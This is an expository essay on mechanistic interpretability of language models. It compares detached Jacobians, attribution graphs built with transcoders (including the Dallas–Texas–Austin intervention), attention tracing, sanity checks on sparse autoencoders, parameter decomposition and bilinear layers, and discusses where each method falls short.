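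The map also depends on which factor we freeze. Consider the unit Swish(x₁) × x₂ at the input (1, 2), where its value is 1.462. Golden freezes Swish(x₁), which gives the map 0.731x₂ and assigns the whole output to x₂. If we instead freeze x₂ and the gating part of Swish, we get the map 1.462x₁, which is also exact at (1, 2) but assigns the whole output to x₁.

Matching one output is an easy requirement to meet even without looking at the model. For any output y and any non-zero input x, let

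```
M = y xᵀ / (xᵀx)

M x = y (xᵀx) / (xᵀx) = y
```

For example, with x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), M has the rows (0.6, 1.2) and (0.2, 0.4), and Mx is (3, 1). For a whole prompt, we can join the embeddings into one long vector, build M the same way, and cut it into one block per token. Anyone who has the prompt and the output vector can write these blocks down. In Llama 3.2 3B, an embedding has 3,072 entries, so the eight blocks for the Marin prompt (one is for a marker at the start) have about 75 million entries in total. Exactness imposes only 3,072 equations on those entries.

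The blocks of M share some of the properties that make the detached Jacobian look meaningful. Each has rank one, the lowest possible. The word nearest to each block's output vector would tend to be the prediction, because that vector points in the direction of y, and the word nearest to its input vector would be the token itself. M might also work for steering, because applying it to a new prompt gives a multiple of the stored activation for "The Golden Gate", and adding a stored activation is already a common way to steer a model. The steering trials would be more informative with M as a control.

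The detached Jacobian is more informative than M because it is built from the model's weights. Its low rank is a real finding, since the algebra does not require it. Its matrix for each token describes how the model carries information from that token, given the frozen factors, whereas the blocks of M differ only in the embedding they contain. Its singular vectors also yield words such as "highway" and "exit", which appear in neither the prompt nor the prediction. M could produce them only if their embeddings happened to be similar to those of words that do appear. These words suggest that the model represents related concepts on the way to its answer, but to find out whether it uses a concept, a researcher has to isolate it, change it and see what happens.

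### How an attribution graph keeps the intermediate steps

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic begin by replacing the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the same input, using a very large number of hidden units, only a few of which are active at once. These units serve as the features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) had already used transcoders for circuit analysis in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

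The transcoder only approximates the MLPs, so Ameisen and colleagues make further changes for each prompt:

1. At every layer and position, they subtract the transcoder's output from the true MLP output and add the difference back as a constant, called an error term.
2. They freeze the attention weights and the divisors in normalization.
3. They calculate the direct effect of each active feature on every later feature and on the output scores.

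With the error terms in place, all activations and scores match the original model exactly. The input to a feature t, before its own threshold, is then a sum over earlier sources:

```
input to t  =  sum over s of  a(s) × w(s→t)
```

The sources are token embeddings, error terms and earlier features. The activation of a source is a(s), and w(s→t) is the total effect of all linear paths from s to t. Each term in the sum becomes an edge of the attribution graph.

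We could collapse this graph into something like Golden's system by multiplying the weights along each path from a token to the output and adding the products. This would give one linear map per token plus a constant containing the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this collapse by stopping the derivative at each MLP, so that it never passes through a feature. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the method to Qwen-3 models, likewise detaches the features' activations so that "no gradients flow through them". A feature's activation therefore appears in the graph as a quantity with its own causes and effects.

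The attribution graph's exact match to the model is no better as evidence of a mechanistic explanation than the detached Jacobian's. If every transcoder feature were useless, the error terms would supply the whole MLP output and the match would still be perfect. More useful evidence is how much of the MLP output the features account for, and whether changing them has the effects the graph predicts.

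### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues asked whether it first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

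They labelled features by looking at texts that activate them, then grouped features with related meanings by hand. In the resulting graph, the "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which promote features for saying "Austin". The "capital" features promote features for saying the name of a capital, and these also promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips "Texas".

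They then tested the graph in the original model by pushing groups of features to negative values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

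In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They took a set of "California" features from a second prompt, which had Oakland instead of Dallas. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps to places that were not US states also worked, but some needed a stronger intervention.

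No matrix from tokens to output could have predicted this result, because the prompt still contained "Dallas" and such a matrix has no entry for Texas. The test also supports a claim it could have refuted, since changing the state would not have changed the answer if the model had relied only on the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects. They warn that their procedure for changing features guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they put most weight on changes in the model's answers.

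Graphs can also help explain why a feature is on. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds two-digit numbers such as 36 + 59. With attention frozen, a feature's input is the sum of a contribution from each number, plus a constant. Write f(a, b) for this input. Then

```
f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)
```

If a feature is on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. The same kind of argument showed that one affine map cannot do modular addition. Haiku has intermediate features that activate on combinations of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and these promote answers ending in 5. A separate route estimates the size of the sum.

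When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92. The explanation of the separate routes seems right, but it doesn't predict every digit.

### What frozen attention leaves out

The edges show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The graph does not explain how the model found that word, which depends on the frozen attention weights. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options. Ameisen and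 colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. They also kept attention fixed in their interventions, so those experiments could not reveal effects caused by changes in where the model attends.

The attribution graph explains feature activations in terms of earlier features, but it takes the attention weights as given. It therefore leaves those weights unexplained, just as an affine map with frozen gates leaves the gates unexplained, although the graph's omission affects a smaller part of the computation. The detached Jacobian takes both the MLP gates and the attention weights as given.

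*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, addresses part of the problem. Before softmax, an attention score is the dot product of a query vector from the position that receives information and a key vector from the position that supplies it. If we write the activations at both positions as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and errors. A pair with a large term helps explain why the model attended to the key's position.

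For the second mention of the aunt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side made the model predict generic names instead of "Sally". In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attended to features that marked the correct answer. Moving those features to another option changed the model's choice.

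To separate the contributions of different heads, Kamath and colleagues switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders, which describe the residual stream at each layer. The derivative then has to pass through the MLPs, so the effects between features are no longer linear, and the explanation may apply only to the prompt under study. The method also explains each attention score separately, but softmax makes positions compete, so a full explanation would also have to cover why the model did not attend elsewhere.

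Others have tried different ways to include attention. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for small subspaces in which query and key features align, in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has built models that replace both attention and MLPs with interpretable parts. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs made this way for Qwen3-1.7B.

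### The price of using features

Without error terms, the features are far from exact. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had ten million features and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. For Haiku, the error was 21.7 per cent with thirty million features. When they replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs and applied no corrections, it chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. They had left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident, so this figure is for fairly hard cases.

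Error terms also leave gaps in explanations, because they feed into features but are themselves unexplained. For one prompt, which disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph could not show how the model recognised the request.

Even when the features reproduce an activation well, they may do so by a different route from the original MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and to the corrected replacement. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. Predictions of how much one feature affects another were better, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between predicted influence and the effect of removing the earlier feature. The cross-layer design can also hide repeated steps by merging them.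 In one example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder hid this.

An attribution graph normally shows only active features, so it can miss a step that switches a feature off. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To find this suppression, the researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin. In the small model of the dog-head circuit, an affine map missed the right-facing unit for the same reason.

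People also have to interpret the graphs. Pruning can remove about nine-tenths of the nodes while losing a fifth of the explained influence, but hundreds of nodes may remain. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as success cases, so the Dallas and Austin example shows that the method can find a real intermediate step but doesn't show that it usually does.

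### Do sparse features beat random ones?

The case for attribution graphs depends on their features being units that the model uses. Several studies of sparse autoencoders have questioned whether the usual tests can show this. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), autoencoders fitted to transformers with random weights often scored about as well as those fitted to trained transformers. The scores measured reconstruction and how well a language model could describe when a feature was active. A random transformer has learned nothing, so a high score doesn't establish that a feature belongs to a learned computation.

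In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial data. They made each 100-entry vector by adding up a few of 3,200 known features, some of which occurred much more often than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its data well and still miss most of the features.

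Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models, forcing the feature directions in some of them to stay close to their random starting values. These scored about the same as ordinary autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72), and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so training could still change these features considerably. When they froze the directions completely, the gap was larger on some tests. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62.

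The editing result raises doubts about the Texas experiment. A typical editing test transfers part of the representation of Tokyo into that of Paris, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. This resembles swapping Texas for California. But in the editing test a training procedure picks the features to transfer, while Lindsey and colleagues chose theirs by meaning before seeing the effects. I think the Sacramento result is still good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step, but weaker evidence that these features are the right way to divide up that representation.

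Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, and they describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that good functional scores do not guarantee that the features are reproducible.

Circuits have done better against random baselines. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 discovered circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. But this tests which connections matter for a task, and gives little evidence about whether sparse features are the right nodes to connect.

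### Splitting the weights

Another approach is to take apart the model's own weights, which avoids training a substitute for its MLPs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

```
W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + ... + remainder
```

Each part is a rank-one matrix that detects one direction, v, in its input and writes another, u, to its output. The parts and the remainder add up exactly to the original matrix, and training keeps the remainder small. A second network estimates which parts matter at each position in a text. Training then favours decompositions in which few parts matter at once.

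The matrix yxᵀ/(xᵀx) has the same rank-one form, so another condition is needed to rule out parts that merely memorise outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a similar false explanation, which has a separate component for every input and switches on only that component when the input occurs. It reproduces every training output but amounts to a lookup table. To rule it out, they require that the parts marked as unimportant for an input can be removed fully, partly or not at all, in any combination, without changing the output much. A component invented for one input would fail this test when left on for another. The test is much stricter than requiring agreement at one point, because the explanation of one prompt must still hold when the parts needed for other prompts are added.

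Nobody can test every combination, so the procedure tries random ones and searches for the most damaging ones. It produced about 10,000 parts that the model used, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the method up to eight times as many parts, the number in use barely changed. But the number of transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to the number allowed, partly because the transcoders split general features into narrower ones.

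The method also works on attention. Bushnaq and colleagues found one part of the query weights and one part of the key weights that together make the model attend to recent tokens. Both parts span several heads, and removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Analyzing one head at a time would have split this mechanism among the heads. Bushnaq and colleagues also changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing a single part by hand.

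But only the full sum of the weights is exact, not the short explanation of a prompt. Keeping only the parts marked as having any importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Under the standard training methods, the decomposition still balanced accuracy and sparsity better than transcoders did, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objective.

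The protection against false explanations is also incomplete. A 20-step search for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant parts found ones that changed the model's output moderately (a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original), but a 320-step search found ones that changed it drastically (40.2). Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness to demand. They also say that their graphs of how the parts affect each other do not yet explain the computation, because they have only begun to study how the parts interact at the MLPs' nonlinear units.

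### Layers that are easier to take apart

One can avoid freezing gates in the MLPs by training a model with a different kind of layer. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study layers whose units compute (w·x) × (v·x), the product of two weighted sums. This is the gated unit from Golden's models without the Swish function. Any output of such a layer has the form

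```
xᵀQx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + ...
```

where Q is a symmetric matrix calculated from the weights, and λᵢ and qᵢ are its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The formula is exact for every input, and each term shows what the layer looks for. For example,

```
x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²
```

This also avoids having to choose which factor to freeze. At (1, 2), freezing one factor of x₁x₂ would assign the whole output to the other factor, while the formula describes how the two inputs interact.

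In networks trained on MNIST, only a few eigenvalues were large. Some of the leading eigenvectors for the digit 5 responded to its top stroke at different positions, and others to its lower part. Keeping a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by just 0.01 per cent. In another test, the hidden rule was whether an image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or its photographic negative. Pearce and colleagues recovered the rule from the weights alone, because one dominant eigenvector computed this similarity. Another group had needed the training data and a hint to find the same rule in a conventional network. In a small language model, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not".

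Of these methods, this one comes closest to being exact and having readable parts, but its exact formula covers only one layer. Stacking two such layers produces fourth powers of the input, and attention still needs a separate explanation. The eigenvectors are always perpendicular to one another, so they can't match every feature in superposition. The formula would still be exact even if its terms mixed several features.

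Bilinear layers perform almost as well as the gated layers in current models, but a model has to be trained with them from the start. The same applies to transformers in which training forces most weights to be zero. In one such model, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found a single short description of each weight's purpose for 12 to 31 per cent of the weights. The model's arithmetic is just as exact for the remaining weights, but nobody has a comparably short description of what they do.
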